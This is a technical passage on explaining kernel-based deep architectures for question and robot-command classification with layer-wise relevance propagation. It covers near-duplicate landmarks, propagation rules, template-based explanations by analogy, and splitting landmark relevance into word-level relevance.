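A rectified linear unit outputs either zⱼ or zero, so xⱼ/zⱼ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Those are also the two slopes of the rectifier. Adding up over all units *j* therefore gives xᵢ times the slope of the score with respect to xᵢ, which is the same statement one layer further down. At the bottom of a KDA it becomes

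relevance of landmark *i* = cᵢ × ∂score/∂cᵢ

A landmark's relevance is its similarity to the new sentence times the slope of the logit with respect to that similarity. In the Zimbabwe example, the California question has a similarity of 0.83 and a relevance of 3.4, so the slope for the LOCATION logit is about 4.1. For the Mozambique question, the slope is −0.45. Any standard neural-network library can compute these slopes, so a KDA doesn't need special LRP software.

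The score's sensitivity to a landmark is different from the landmark's contribution to the score. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a formula in which future capital is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Capital is far more sensitive to the second investment, but with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total. Similarly, the landmark to which the score is most sensitive may contribute little if the new question hardly resembles it.

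Setting a similarity to zero can switch hidden units on or off, so removing the California question is certain to lower the logit by exactly its relevance of 3.4 only if the network behaves linearly. Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compare can match the effect of removing inputs for every possible set of inputs. They also removed random sets of inputs and correlated the change in the score with the summed relevances of the removed inputs. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an input's effect. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed with each other and the correlation was close to perfect.

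The KDA has two hidden layers, so it should behave more like the film-review network than like Inception. With 1,000 landmarks, its question classifier was only 0.6 points more accurate than a linear one. Neither fact proves that the KDA behaves linearly on a given question, but one can check by setting a similarity to zero and rerunning the hidden layers, which takes little compute.

### What happens when two landmarks are nearly the same

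The formula causes a problem when landmarks closely resemble each other. The following is my analysis of the formulas, not a published finding, and I would need to examine trained KDAs to learn how often the problem occurs.

Let landmarks A and B have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and let a new question have a similarity of 0.8 to A and 0.7 to B. To keep the arithmetic visible, let the score be simply the sum of the two Nyström coordinates, without hidden layers. The matrix W of similarities between the landmarks has the singular values 1.9 and 0.1. The direction that belongs to 1.9 adds the two similarities, and the one that belongs to 0.1 subtracts them:

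x̃₁ = (0.8 + 0.7) / √(2 × 1.9) = 0.77

x̃₂ = (0.8 − 0.7) / √(2 × 0.1) = 0.22

The score is 0.99, and LRP divides it like this:

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x̃₁ | +0.41 | +0.36 | 0.77 |
| Share of x̃₂ | +1.79 | −1.57 | 0.22 |
| Relevance | +2.20 | −1.21 | 0.99 |

So A appears to be strong evidence for the class and B strong evidence against it, even though A and B are nearly the same sentence and the new question resembles both.

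Nearly all of this comes from x̃₂, which depends on the small difference between the two similarities. The factor S^(−1/2) divides that difference by the square root of a small singular value, and LRP applies the same enlarged weight to each similarity separately. If A and B have a similarity of ρ, the weight is 1/√(2(1 − ρ)), which is 2.2 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. With ρ at 0.99 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.75, the score is 1.13 but the relevances are +6.06 and −4.93. The same effect occurs in regression, where two almost identical predictors can get large coefficients with opposite signs. It disappears for exact duplicates, because the singular value is then zero and the pseudo-inverse leaves that direction out.

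The relevances are arithmetically correct, since the score would fall if the similarity to B rose while the similarity to A stayed the same. But A and B are so close that no sentence can resemble one much more than the other. With a normalised kernel and ρ at 0.9, the two similarities can differ by at most 0.45. A deletion test that set B's similarity to zero would raise the score from 0.99 to 2.20, but no sentence could produce that pair of similarities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this sort of extrapolation among the common failures of attribution methods, under the name "off-manifold".

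Training may soften the problem. A coordinate like x̃₂ varies little from one sentence to the next, and the penalty on large weights discourages the network from relying on it unless it helps with the classification. Raising ε does little: at 0.01, the shares of x̃₂ only fall from +1.79 and −1.57 to +1.71 and −1.50. More direct remedies do better in the example:

| Change | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
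| None | +2.20 | −1.21 | 0.99 |
| Drop the singular value 0.1 | +0.41 | +0.36 | 0.77 |
| Add 0.1 to both singular values | +1.66 | −0.76 | 0.91 |
| Replace B with a landmark whose similarity is 0.3 to A and 0.4 to the question | +1.17 | −0.09 | 1.08 |
| Add up the relevance of A and B | +0.99 for the pair | | 0.99 |

Dropping small singular values removes the effect completely, but it also removes whatever the classifier could learn from the difference between A and B. This could be a problem for a pair like the questions about the capital of Ethiopia and the population of Nigeria, which have different labels although the kernel rates them as nearly identical. If both questions are landmarks, the direction with the small singular value separates the two classes. Large opposite relevances would then be a fair description of how the network classifies them. Adding a constant to the singular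 values instead keeps the direction but reduces its weight. Either change should come before training, so that the hidden layers learn from the altered vectors.

Varied landmarks seem the better choice for a new system. Comparing landmarks in pairs isn't enough, because a small singular value can also arise when one landmark is nearly a combination of several others. The adaptive sampling method of Chen and colleagues covers this case because it considers all the current landmarks together.

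Adding up relevance over clusters is the only one of these remedies that leaves an already trained network unchanged. The sum is stable because the large shares cancel, but the explanation then has to use a group of questions or a representative. It would also be wise to cluster only landmarks with the same label, because otherwise the relevance of the Ethiopian and Nigerian questions would cancel out.

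### Other ways to divide the relevance

Other LRP rules limit such shares by treating positive and negative contributions separately. The αβ-rule is

R(i←j) = [ (1 + β) × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σ z⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σ z⁻ ] × Rⱼ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the contributions and α stands for 1 + β. (Bach and colleagues write it with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so the sign of β differs between papers.) With β at 0, only the positive contributions receive anything, which gives the positive-only or z⁺-rule. The γ-rule is less drastic. It replaces each zᵢⱼ in the basic ratio by zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺, so that positive contributions count for more. With γ at 0 it is the basic ratio rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule.

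Applied to the Nyström layer in the example with A and B, the rules give:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, with ε close to zero | +2.20 | −1.21 |
| γ-rule, with γ = 1 | +0.81 | +0.19 |
| Positive-only | +0.63 | +0.36 |

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2026) explains why the shares stay small. Under the αβ-rule, the total positive relevance after one layer is at most 1 + β times the starting relevance, however large the weights are. The corresponding limit for a gradient grows with the size of the weights, which in a KDA include S^(−1/2).

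Even so, these rules are a poor fit for the Nyström layer. The singular value decomposition fixes each direction only up to its sign, so a program may return x̃₂ as −0.22 instead. If the next weight also changes sign, the network computes the same score for every sentence, and gradient × input gives the same relevances as before. But the positive-only rule now credits x̃₂ to B instead of A, which changes the relevances from +0.63 and +0.36 to +0.41 and +0.58. An arbitrary choice inside a numerical library would therefore decide which question appears in the explanation. This too is an analysis of the formulas. The positive-only rule suits units that a rectifier keeps at zero or above, but Nyström coordinates can be negative.

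Using a positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the ε-rule in the Nyström layer would bring back the large shares for near-duplicates. A positive-only rule also can't show evidence against a class when it starts from a positive score. Ancona and colleagues found that such evidence exists, since the score went up when they removed inputs with negative relevance.

In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three image classifiers, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan found that explanations became less faithful when the β setting was too high or the γ setting too low. A γ of zero is the basic ratio rule, so the result suggests caution in using that rule with deep image networks. It is much less clear whether the same applies to a network with two hidden layers.

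### Rules that lose track of the class

A more serious objection to the positive-only family is that explanations from several of its rules hardly depend on the later layers of the network, as *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows. Since the last layer separates the classes, such an explanation can be almost the same for every class.

A positive-only rule turns each layer into a matrix of non-negative shares, and passing relevance down through the network means multiplying by one matrix after another. Suppose every layer has two units. The left one passes 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right, and the right one passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left unit has 70% of it after one layer, 61% after two and 58% after three. If it all starts on the right, the left unit has 40%, then 52%,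 then 56%. The gap between the two cases shrinks from 30 points after one layer to less than three after three layers. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the starting class can change the overall size of the relevances but not their pattern.

They tested this on 200 images per network, using two large image classifiers (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a small one with six layers. With the positive-only rule, VGG-16's explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. They also started the propagation from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured how closely the results aligned at the bottom of the network, with 1 meaning the same direction. Most of the rules reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the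 positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999, so the effect doesn't need a very deep network.

The proof covers the positive-only rule and two closely related methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation. For the αβ-rule with β = 1, the evidence is experimental. With β = 4, the convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the explanations were noisy. Mixed schemes, with the basic ratio rule in the last dense layers and the αβ-rule below, helped only partly. Relevance from the dense layers could change the brightness of whole image regions but not which details stood out within them.

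Gradient × input doesn't converge in this way because its tables contain negative entries, so Sixt and colleagues exempt the basic ratio rule. The exemption extends to the ε-rule in a KDA as long as ε is small. A KDA with a positive-only rule would be at risk of this convergence, since all its layers are dense and dense layers meet the theorem's conditions.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to invent LRP, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They criticise a test, also used by Sixt and colleagues, that replaces the weights of the upper layers with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes. They prove that the usual measure of change favours noise, so an explanation made of random dots would pass with an excellent score. They also argue that part of a faithful explanation should stay the same under the test.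 If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the input, the layers above can't respond to it either, so that part should stay irrelevant whatever happens to the upper layers.

A landmark with almost no similarity to the new question will usually get almost no relevance, even if someone has scrambled the hidden layers, because similarity is one of the two factors multiplied to give the relevance. So when two networks with the same landmarks give similar explanations, part of the agreement comes from the kernel and is not evidence that the networks make decisions in the same way.

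Binder, Weber and colleagues also covered up parts of images and measured how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants identified the important regions much better than gradient × input did. This is a good reason not to reject a rule on the randomisation test alone. These results don't refute the theorem, which concerns products of matrices and doesn't depend on the test. An explanation can mark the important parts of a picture correctly and still fail to distinguish evidence for a cat from evidence for a dog, especially when each picture contains only one object. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a similar interpretation, in which the modified rules represent the information the network used and not a score for each input.

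Explanations by landmark use one question as a reason for LOCATION and another as a reason against it, so the propagation rule must distinguish between classes. This favours the ε-rule for a KDA, despite its weaker results on deep image classifiers. A quick way to test another rule is to propagate relevance once from the LOCATION logit and once from the NUMBER logit. If both runs rank the same landmarks highest with the same signs, the rule is probably not explaining the choice between the two classes.

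## Turning landmark relevance into a written explanation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns a relevance score to each of the question classifier's 500 landmarks. To turn these scores into a sentence, Croce and colleagues rank the landmarks by relevance, keep a few from each end of the ranking, drop those whose labels don't fit the prediction, and put the rest into a template. Dropping landmarks makes the explanations easier to read but can hide most of the evidence.

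### Choosing which landmarks to mention

An explanation needs a sentence *s*, a class *C* and a number τ, which is +1 for the claim "*s* is *C*" and −1 for "*s* is not *C*". A landmark is *active* if it is among the *k* landmarks with the most positive relevance or the *k* with the most negative. Croce and colleagues set *k* to 5 in their 2019 auditing paper, so at most ten of the 500 landmarks are active for any question.

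An active landmark is *consistent* if its own label supports the claim, which means that this product is positive:

δ(C_ℓ, C) · a(ℓ, s) · τ

C_ℓ is the label of landmark ℓ, and δ is +1 if that label is *C* and −1 if it isn't. The activation a(ℓ, s) is +1 for an active landmark with positive relevance, −1 for one with negative relevance and 0 for all other landmarks. (The published formula has a *q* in place of the *s*, evidently a misprint.)

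For the claim that "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" asks for a LOCATION, τ is +1 and the possible cases are:

| Landmark | δ | a | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question about the capital of California (LOCATION), positive relevance | +1 | +1 | +1 | Consistent |
| An ENTITY question with positive relevance | −1 | +1 | −1 | Dropped |
| A LOCATION question with negative relevance | +1 | −1 | −1 | Dropped |
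| The question about the population of Mozambique (NUMBER), negative relevance | −1 | −1 | +1 | Consistent |
| Any landmark that isn't active | +1 or −1 | 0 | 0 | Dropped |

For the claim that the Zimbabwe question does *not* ask for a NUMBER, *C* becomes NUMBER and τ becomes −1. The Mozambique question now has a δ of +1 and an activation of −1, so the product is again +1 and the program can use the Mozambique question as a reason.

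### The three templates

The standard example is the robot command "Put this plate in the center of the table", in which "this plate" is the THEME of a frame called PLACING. Each template gives a different reason for that label:

| Template | Landmarks used | Reason given for "this plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | The consistent landmark with the highest relevance | It recalls "the soap" in "Can you put the soap in the washing machine?" |
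| Conjunctive | Several consistent landmarks with positive relevance, here two | It recalls "the soap", and also "my coat" in "Hang my coat in the closet in the bedroom" |
| Contrastive | The most positive and the most negative consistent landmark | It recalls "the soap", and it isn't the GOAL because it doesn't recall "on the counter" in "Put the plate on the counter" |

In their 2018 workshop paper, Croce and colleagues called the first two templates "basic" and "multiplicative", and they wrote "similar to" where the later version has "recalls me of". The later wording is better because a reader of "similar to" would probably assume that the program had looked up the most similar sentence, when it actually chooses by LRP score. *On the Readability of Deep Learning Models* (Croce, Rossini and Basili, 2018) points out that kernel similarity is the same whatever the task, whereas LRP scores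 depend on what the network has learned to tell apart.

All three templates follow a pattern that argumentation theorists call argument by analogy, in which a claim holds for one case because it holds for a comparable one. The templates leave out what makes the cases comparable, so the reader has to work it out.

A second landmark can show the reader which part of the first one matters. The conjunctive template uses two landmarks to explain why "How many Admirals are there in the U.S. Navy?" asks for a NUMBER. One is "How many words are there in the Spanish language?", and the other asks how many sides an obelisk has. The first shares the phrase "how many … are there in the" with the new question, but the second shares only "how many". A reader who compares all three questions will conclude that "how many" is what matters, and Croce and colleagues interpret the example the same way.

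### The trouble with "does not recall"

The negative half of the contrastive template describes nearly the opposite of the actual computation. Relevance is similarity times slope, so a landmark that doesn't resemble the sentence at all has zero relevance and can't be active. A landmark usually has to resemble the sentence quite a lot to be among the five most negative.

In the Zimbabwe example, the question shares four of its six words with "What is the population of Mozambique?", and this resemblance counted slightly against LOCATION. The contrastive template would instead give the explanation that the question isn't a NUMBER because it doesn't recall the Mozambique question.

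In some odder published cases, the explanation contrasts a word or phrase with itself. In "I would like some cutlery can you get me some?", the program labels "me" as the BENEFICIARY of BRINGING. It rules out COTHEME, the role of someone who is being followed, on the grounds that "me" is different from "me" in "Would you please follow me to the kitchen?" Rossini and colleagues give an Italian example in which "dal tavolo" ("from the table") supposedly does not recall "dal tavolo" in another command. A charitable reader will take this to mean that the same words play a different role, which is helpful to point out but isn't what is written.

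The reasoning has a second gap, because negative relevance for THEME means only that resemblance to "on the counter" lowered the THEME score. The same resemblance may well have raised the GOAL score. The published notation has one relevance value for each landmark and sentence, with no index for the class, so the program seems to run LRP once, from the predicted class. A claim about GOAL also requires running LRP from the GOAL score.

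The explanation could easily be worded more accurately: "'This plate' is the THEME mainly because it resembles 'the soap'. It also resembles 'on the counter', which counted against THEME."

### What happens when no landmark fits

If no active landmark is consistent, the program outputs "s is C but I don't know why". For a positive claim, this should happen when none of the *k* landmarks with the most positive relevance has the predicted label. (The formal definition overlooks a case. If the only consistent landmark has negative relevance, the fallback doesn't apply, but the positive template has nothing to cite either. The sensible thing would be to use the fallback there too.)

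Rossini and colleagues describe the choice of *k* as a trade-off. With a low *k*, the program uses only highly relevant landmarks, but it more often finds no explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the most relevant landmarks independently has a 50% chance of carrying the predicted label. The program would then fail to explain half of its predictions with *k* at 1 and about 3% with *k* at 5.

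Croce and colleagues set *k* to 5 after trying small samples of the data, and they report that slightly different values made no particular difference to the explanations. This is because the singleton template always uses the highest-ranked landmark with the right label, and raising *k* only adds landmarks further down the ranking, so it can't change an explanation that already exists. The same is true of each half of the contrastive template, and of the conjunctive template once it has its full number of landmarks. The choice of *k* therefore mostly affects how often the program finds no explanation.

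A large *k* would suppress a useful warning. "I don't know why" means that the examples that most influenced the prediction all belong to other classes, and Croce and colleagues want a missing explanation to hint at a wrong classification. With *k* at 500, the warning would almost never appear, because some landmark nearly always has the predicted label and a little positive relevance.

The cut-off also depends only on rank, so the explanation would read the same whether the top landmark accounted for most of the score or a hundredth of it.

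### Good and bad explanations

Croce and colleagues discuss several explanations individually, including some that went wrong. In one successful example, the program labels "Where is the Mall of the America?" LOCATION because it resembles the landmark "What town was the setting for The Music Man?" The two questions share only "the" and a form of "to be", and the landmark lacks the obvious clue, "where". Croce and colleagues rate the explanation as high-quality because both questions ask for the same specific kind of place. A word-counting kernel would probably not have found this analogy.

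The failure on "Mexican pesos are worth what in U.S. dollars?" has equally little overlap. The program wrongly labels the question DESCRIPTION and gives its resemblance to "What is the Bernoulli Principle?" as the reason, but the two share only "what" and a form of "to be". All the annotators called the explanation incoherent. This is how the method should work when the classifier makes a mistake, because a reader who sees the explanation would not trust the label.

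An explanation exposes an error in this way only if the wrong class offers no plausible analogy. For "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?", the classifier chooses NUMBER, while the dataset's label is ENTITY. The explanation plausibly supports NUMBER by comparing the question to "What is the population of Mozambique?", and rules out ENTITY by contrasting it with "What is a fear of slime?" Croce and colleagues suggest that the question could be asking either what the sales tax is or what its rate is. Most people would probably want the rate, so it is debatable whether the classifier made a mistake.

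Croce and colleagues also judge this explanation differently in two 2018 papers. The workshop paper calls it "perfectly fine" because it expresses the reason for the decision well. *On the Readability of Deep Learning Models* calls it "actually misleading" because the label is wrong. Both descriptions are reasonable by different standards. An explanation of why the classifier chose NUMBER can be faithful even when NUMBER is wrong, but someone using explanations to catch errors would have missed this error.

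Some explanations are true but uninformative. The program explains that "What is angiotensin?" doesn't ask for a NUMBER because it is different from "What was Einstein's IQ?", but nobody would have guessed NUMBER. Croce and colleagues note that a contrast with ENTITY or DESCRIPTION would have been more informative. An Italian example has the same weakness. For "Vai in camera da letto" ("Go to the bedroom"), the program explains that the bedroom isn't the place to bring something from, although the command doesn't mention bringing anything.

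The template picks the landmark with the most negative relevance, whatever its class. This seems fixable by having the program take the class with the second-highest score instead and explain the difference between the top two scores, as the previous section described. For angiotensin, the explanation would probably contrast ENTITY with DESCRIPTION.

Contrast works best when the two landmarks are nearly the same. To explain the role of "the washer" in "Robot can you open the washer?", the program uses "close the jar" as the analogy and "take the jar to the table of the kitchen" as the contrast, so the reader can see at once that the verb makes the difference.

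### What the consistency filter hides

The input to the network is a list of similarities, with nothing to mark which landmark has which label. The labels affect the network only through training. So an ENTITY question can have positive relevance for NUMBER, and it can have more of it than any NUMBER question does. As an invented example, suppose the classifier chooses NUMBER and these are the five landmarks with the most positive relevance:

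| Rank | Label of the landmark | Relevance for NUMBER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ENTITY | +1.2 |
| 2 | ENTITY | +1.0 |
| 3 | DESCRIPTION | +0.7 |
| 4 | NUMBER | +0.4 |
| 5 | HUMAN | +0.2 |

The singleton template uses the fourth landmark. The reader sees a NUMBER question given as the reason for predicting NUMBER, but cannot tell that it supplied 0.4 of the 3.5 points in the table, or that three questions of other classes supplied 2.9. The same may have happened with the pesos question. Its explanation uses "What is the Bernoulli Principle?", which could have been the most relevant landmark or just the only DESCRIPTION question in the top five.

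The filter also hides problems with near-duplicate landmarks. In the earlier example, landmarks A and B were almost the same sentence but had relevances of +2.20 and −1.21. If both carry the predicted label, the filter removes B as inconsistent. The reader sees only A, which looks like a strong and simple reason for the prediction.

Croce and colleagues compare "What was FDR's dog's name?", an ENTITY question, with "What was J.F.K.'s wife's name?", a HUMAN question. The kernel value between the questions is 0.97, but the landmarks they activate have a similarity of only 0.49. The first question activates a landmark about the name of David Letterman's dog, and the second activates "What was Darth Vader's son named?" They conclude that the explanations depend on the trained network and not just on text similarity.

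This comparison only weakly supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. An explanation can only use a landmark with the predicted label as its positive reason, so two questions with different predicted labels can never get the same landmark. A program that ignored LRP and looked up the most similar landmark with the predicted label would also have found different landmarks for the dog and wife questions. A better test would be to count how often this lookup and LRP pick the same landmark. If they nearly always do, LRP adds little to the finished sentence.

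Filtering suits the readers Croce and colleagues have in mind, who have no knowledge of machine learning and would be baffled to read that a question asks for a NUMBER because it resembles a question about an ENTITY. The limit of five also restrains the filter, since a supporting example can't be picked from the entire training set. But filtering hides conflicting evidence, which an auditor needs to see when deciding whether to trust the prediction.

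A fuller report could still be short. For the Zimbabwe question, it would need only the score for LOCATION and one line for each of the three landmarks, giving the landmark's label, similarity and relevance.

With 500 landmarks, the report would list the largest contributions regardless of label, then give one total for the remaining landmarks and another for the biases. If the most relevant landmark has a different label from the prediction, the report should highlight this. Ordinary users could still get the one-sentence version, preferably with the quoted landmark's share of the positive relevance.

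### Extending the explanations

For the Italian robot commands, Rossini and colleagues didn't have the usual dependency trees, so they built simpler trees that mark the verb, the phrase to classify and the other phrases. With 100 landmarks, the classifier correctly labeled 91.2% of about 90 test examples. One of its explanations matches the pronoun "lo" ("it"), in a request to look for a watch, with the noun phrase "una maglietta" ("a T-shirt"), which has the same role in a request to look for a T-shirt.

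Rossini and colleagues emphasise that such pairs, like "open the washer" and "close the jar", have few words in common. But the kernel in these experiments gave equal weight to a tree kernel and a kernel that compares the two commands' frames, so the classifier already had the information that both commands evoke CLOSURE. The analogy is therefore less of a discovery than it appears, although the program still had to identify which role the phrase plays within the frame.

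Croce and colleagues have in mind a household robot that explains its reasons in conversation, so that a person who hears a strange analogy could correct it before it acts. It would help if the robot could also explain what the two commands in the analogy have in common. In *On the Readability of Deep Learning Models*, they plan to select subtrees as evidence. For the commands about "this plate" and "the soap", the evidence might be the verb "put" together with its object, and the person would no longer have to guess what the commands share.

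## From landmarks to the words of the input

A landmark's relevance belongs to a whole sentence, but one can divide it further if the kernel value is a sum with one part for each word of the input. Let K(x, ℓ) be the kernel value between an input x and a landmark ℓ, and let k_t(x, ℓ) be the part that comes from word *t* of the input. Each word then takes the same fraction of the landmark's relevance as it supplied of the similarity:

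R_t = Σ_ℓ R_ℓ × k_t(x, ℓ) / K(x, ℓ)

R_ℓ is the relevance of landmark ℓ, R_t is the relevance of token t, and the sum runs over all landmarks. For each landmark the fractions add up to one, so the total relevance of the tokens equals that of the landmarks. Croce and colleagues compute relevance only as far as the landmarks, so this formula is an extension of their method.

Take the question "What year did Oklahoma become a state?", a kernel that counts shared words, and only two landmarks, with invented relevances for the class NUMBER. Each landmark shares two words with the question, so each of those words gets half of that landmark's relevance:

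| Word of the input | From "The film Jaws was made in what year?" | From "What is the Ohio state bird?" | Token relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| what | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| state | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| did, Oklahoma, become, a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The formula treats the kernel as one more layer of the network. A landmark's relevance is its similarity times a slope, and here the slopes are 0.6 for the *Jaws* question and −0.2 for the Ohio question. The similarity in the slope formula cancels the one in the denominator, which leaves

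R_t = Σ_ℓ slope_ℓ × k_t(x, ℓ)

This form is safer to compute because it still works when a landmark shares no words with the input, whereas the first version would divide zero by zero.

A question of any class can start with "what", yet "what" gets two thirds as much credit as "year" because the example uses only two landmarks. Among 500 landmarks, "what" occurs in questions of every class, so its positive and negative shares partly cancel, while "year" occurs mostly in questions about dates. The contrast between the two words comes from adding up many landmarks. Applying the formula only to the one landmark quoted in a written explanation would give every shared word the same credit and show only which words the two questions share.

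Adding up also helps with near-duplicate landmarks, because their opposite contributions partly cancel on the words they share. In the earlier example, landmarks A and B had relevances of +2.20 and −1.21 although they were almost the same sentence. Suppose all the sentences have ten words, and the new question shares eight words with A and seven of those eight with B. Each of the seven words gets +0.27 from A and −0.17 from B, or about +0.10 in total. The eighth word, which is not in B, gets +0.27 and so stands out.

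### Which kernels split into words

Bach and colleagues worked out this kind of split in 2015 for support vector machines that classify images. Their features were counts of "visual words", which are typical patterns in small patches of an image. They call a kernel *sum-decomposable* if it is a sum of separate kernels, one per feature, and they define the relevance of feature *d* as

R_d = b/V + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k_d(xᵢ, x)

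Here αᵢyᵢ is the weight of training example *i*, b is the bias and V is the number of features. In a kernel-based deep architecture (KDA), the slope for a landmark replaces αᵢyᵢ. The main difference is that the slopes depend on which hidden units are active, while the support vector machine uses the same weights for every input. The bias term doesn't transfer well to text, because giving each word b/V in a vocabulary of several thousand would assign nearly all of the bias to words that aren't in the question.

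The linear kernel on word counts is sum-decomposable, and so is the histogram intersection kernel, which adds up the smaller of the two counts for each word. A dot product between sums of fixed word vectors also splits exactly among the input's words, but a word can then get credit for merely resembling a word in the landmark.

The Gaussian kernel can't be split into a separate term for each feature, because it takes the exponential of a distance that involves all the features at once. For such kernels, Bach and colleagues look for a nearby point where the classifier's score is zero. For each feature, they then multiply the slope at that point by the input's distance from it. These products add up only approximately to the score. The method also suits images better than sentences, because the nearby point might contain a fraction of a word, such as 0.6 of "year", which no real sentence can.

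### Words that no landmark contains

"Oklahoma" received no relevance in the example because neither landmark contains it. Under an exact-match kernel without normalisation, this accurately reflects the model, because replacing "Oklahoma" with "Kentucky" or a nonsense word would not change the similarities the network receives or the answer it gives.

A word that matches nothing in the landmarks gets zero relevance, even if it is important to the question and occurs in the training data. "Oklahoma" could occur in fifty training questions and still have no effect if none of them is a landmark. For "What is angiotensin?", an exact-match kernel would probably match only "what" and "is" to the landmarks, so the class would depend entirely on these two words. The word-level explanation would be faithful, and it would show that the classifier needs better coverage.

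A word's relevance can also be near zero because the word occurs in many landmarks whose shares cancel, as may happen with "what". Any display of token relevance should therefore mark the words that match no landmark, to distinguish them from words with balanced evidence.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the general trade-off: word-count features make similarity very transparent, but they can't match paraphrases and perform relatively poorly on standard benchmarks. A smoothed kernel can match "Oklahoma" with "Ohio" through their word vectors. "Oklahoma" would then get credit, but the reader would have to accept that the two words count as similar.

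### The denominator of a normalised kernel

The denominator of a normalised kernel includes the square root of K(x, x), which depends on every word of the input. The Oklahoma question has seven words, so K(x, x) is 7 under the word-counting kernel. Removing "Oklahoma" lowers it to 6 and raises the similarity to every landmark by 8%. A word that matches no landmark therefore still affects the score, because it reduces the similarity that the matching words produce.

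There are at least two ways to handle this. One can treat the denominator as a constant, which gives the same fractions as before, or one can include it when calculating the slopes. The table compares both with deleting one word at a time, assuming that the landmark relevances are still +1.2 and −0.4 and that the score is linear in the similarities:

| Word | Denominator constant | Denominator included | Fall in the score after deletion |
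|---|---|---|---|
| year | +0.60 | +0.49 | +0.58 |
| what | +0.40 | +0.29 | +0.37 |
| state | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| did, Oklahoma, become, a (each) | 0 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Total, before rounding | +0.80 | 0 | +0.42 |

The effects in the middle column must sum to zero because doubling every word count leaves a normalised similarity unchanged. Including the denominator therefore breaks conservation completely, while holding it constant preserves the total of 0.80 but hides the dilution. Holding it constant seems the better choice for a sentence of normal length, since the three matching words rank the same in all three columns and the hidden effect is small. The effect would be larger for a very short input, where one unmatched word can be a third of the sentence.

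### Tree kernels

A tree kernel assigns the score Δ(n₁, n₂) to the fragments rooted at a pair of nodes, and many of these fragments contain several words or none. Computing token relevance therefore requires passing the score down to the leaves. The method below is derived from the kernel's definition, not from experimental results.

The phrases "a cat" and "a dog" have ten fragments in common under exact matching. Four of them contain the word "a". The other six consist only of grammatical nodes, such as a noun phrase with a determiner and a noun. If "a cat" is the input and "a dog" the landmark, one could divide the ten points in any of these ways:

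| Rule | "a" | "cat" | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only words inside a fragment get credit for it | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Each node in a fragment gets an equal share and passes it to the word it belongs to | 5 | 5 | none |
| All the words below a fragment's top node share it equally | 6 | 4 | none |

All three rules conserve the total, but the share they give "cat" ranges from zero to half. The landmark doesn't contain "cat", but it does contain a noun in a noun phrase, and the second and third rules credit that match to the word. A reader who sees "cat" highlighted would naturally assume that its meaning mattered.

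The first rule is the most transparent because it reports structure separately, which shows how much of the similarity cannot be explained by highlighting words. Structure accounts for 60% of the similarity between the two phrases without decay, and still 54% with both decay factors at 0.4, as in the published question experiments. With a smoothed kernel that gives "cat" and "dog" a similarity of 0.8 (and no decay), the total similarity rises to 14, of which "a" gets 4.4, "cat" 3.6 and structure 6. "Cat" now gets credit of its own because this kernel measures its resemblance to "dog".

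The first rule doesn't require listing the fragments, which would be impossible for real sentences. We can instead multiply each match that involves an input word by that word's switch, which is normally 1. When all the switches are set to *s*, a fragment with *m* words counts *s*ᵐ times its usual amount. The slope with respect to one word's switch, averaged as *s* goes from 0 to 1, is 1/*m* of the fragment's value, so each word in the fragment gets an equal share. The value that remains when *s* is 0 comes from structure. Automatic differentiation can calculate the slopes for all the words in one backward pass through the kernel's recursion. For a seven-word question, a weighted average over four suitably chosen values of *s* is exact, so the whole method takes several times as much computation as evaluating the kernel once.

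With the compositional kernel, a match on a two-word label such as "play" and "instrument" also requires a choice about how to divide the relevance between the two words, because the kernel does not determine each word's share.

### Deleting a word and starting again

One can avoid these conventions by deleting a word, recomputing all the similarities and rerunning the network. The change in the logit then includes the effects of the changed denominator and of any hidden units that switch on or off.

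With tree kernels, deleting each word in turn takes a lot of computation. For a seven-word question and 500 landmarks, it requires 3,500 kernel computations on top of the 500 for the original classification. The total of 4,000 is slightly more than the 3,873 that the full kernel support vector machine needed to classify a question, so explaining a prediction by deletion would cancel the computational saving from using landmarks.

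Deleting a word also damages the parse. Without "year", the Oklahoma question reads "What did Oklahoma become a state?", and a parser may attach "what" to "become" as its object. Without "become", the tree loses the main verb that connects its other parts. A changed link near the top of the tree can alter the similarity to many landmarks, so the change in the score reflects both the missing word and the new tree.

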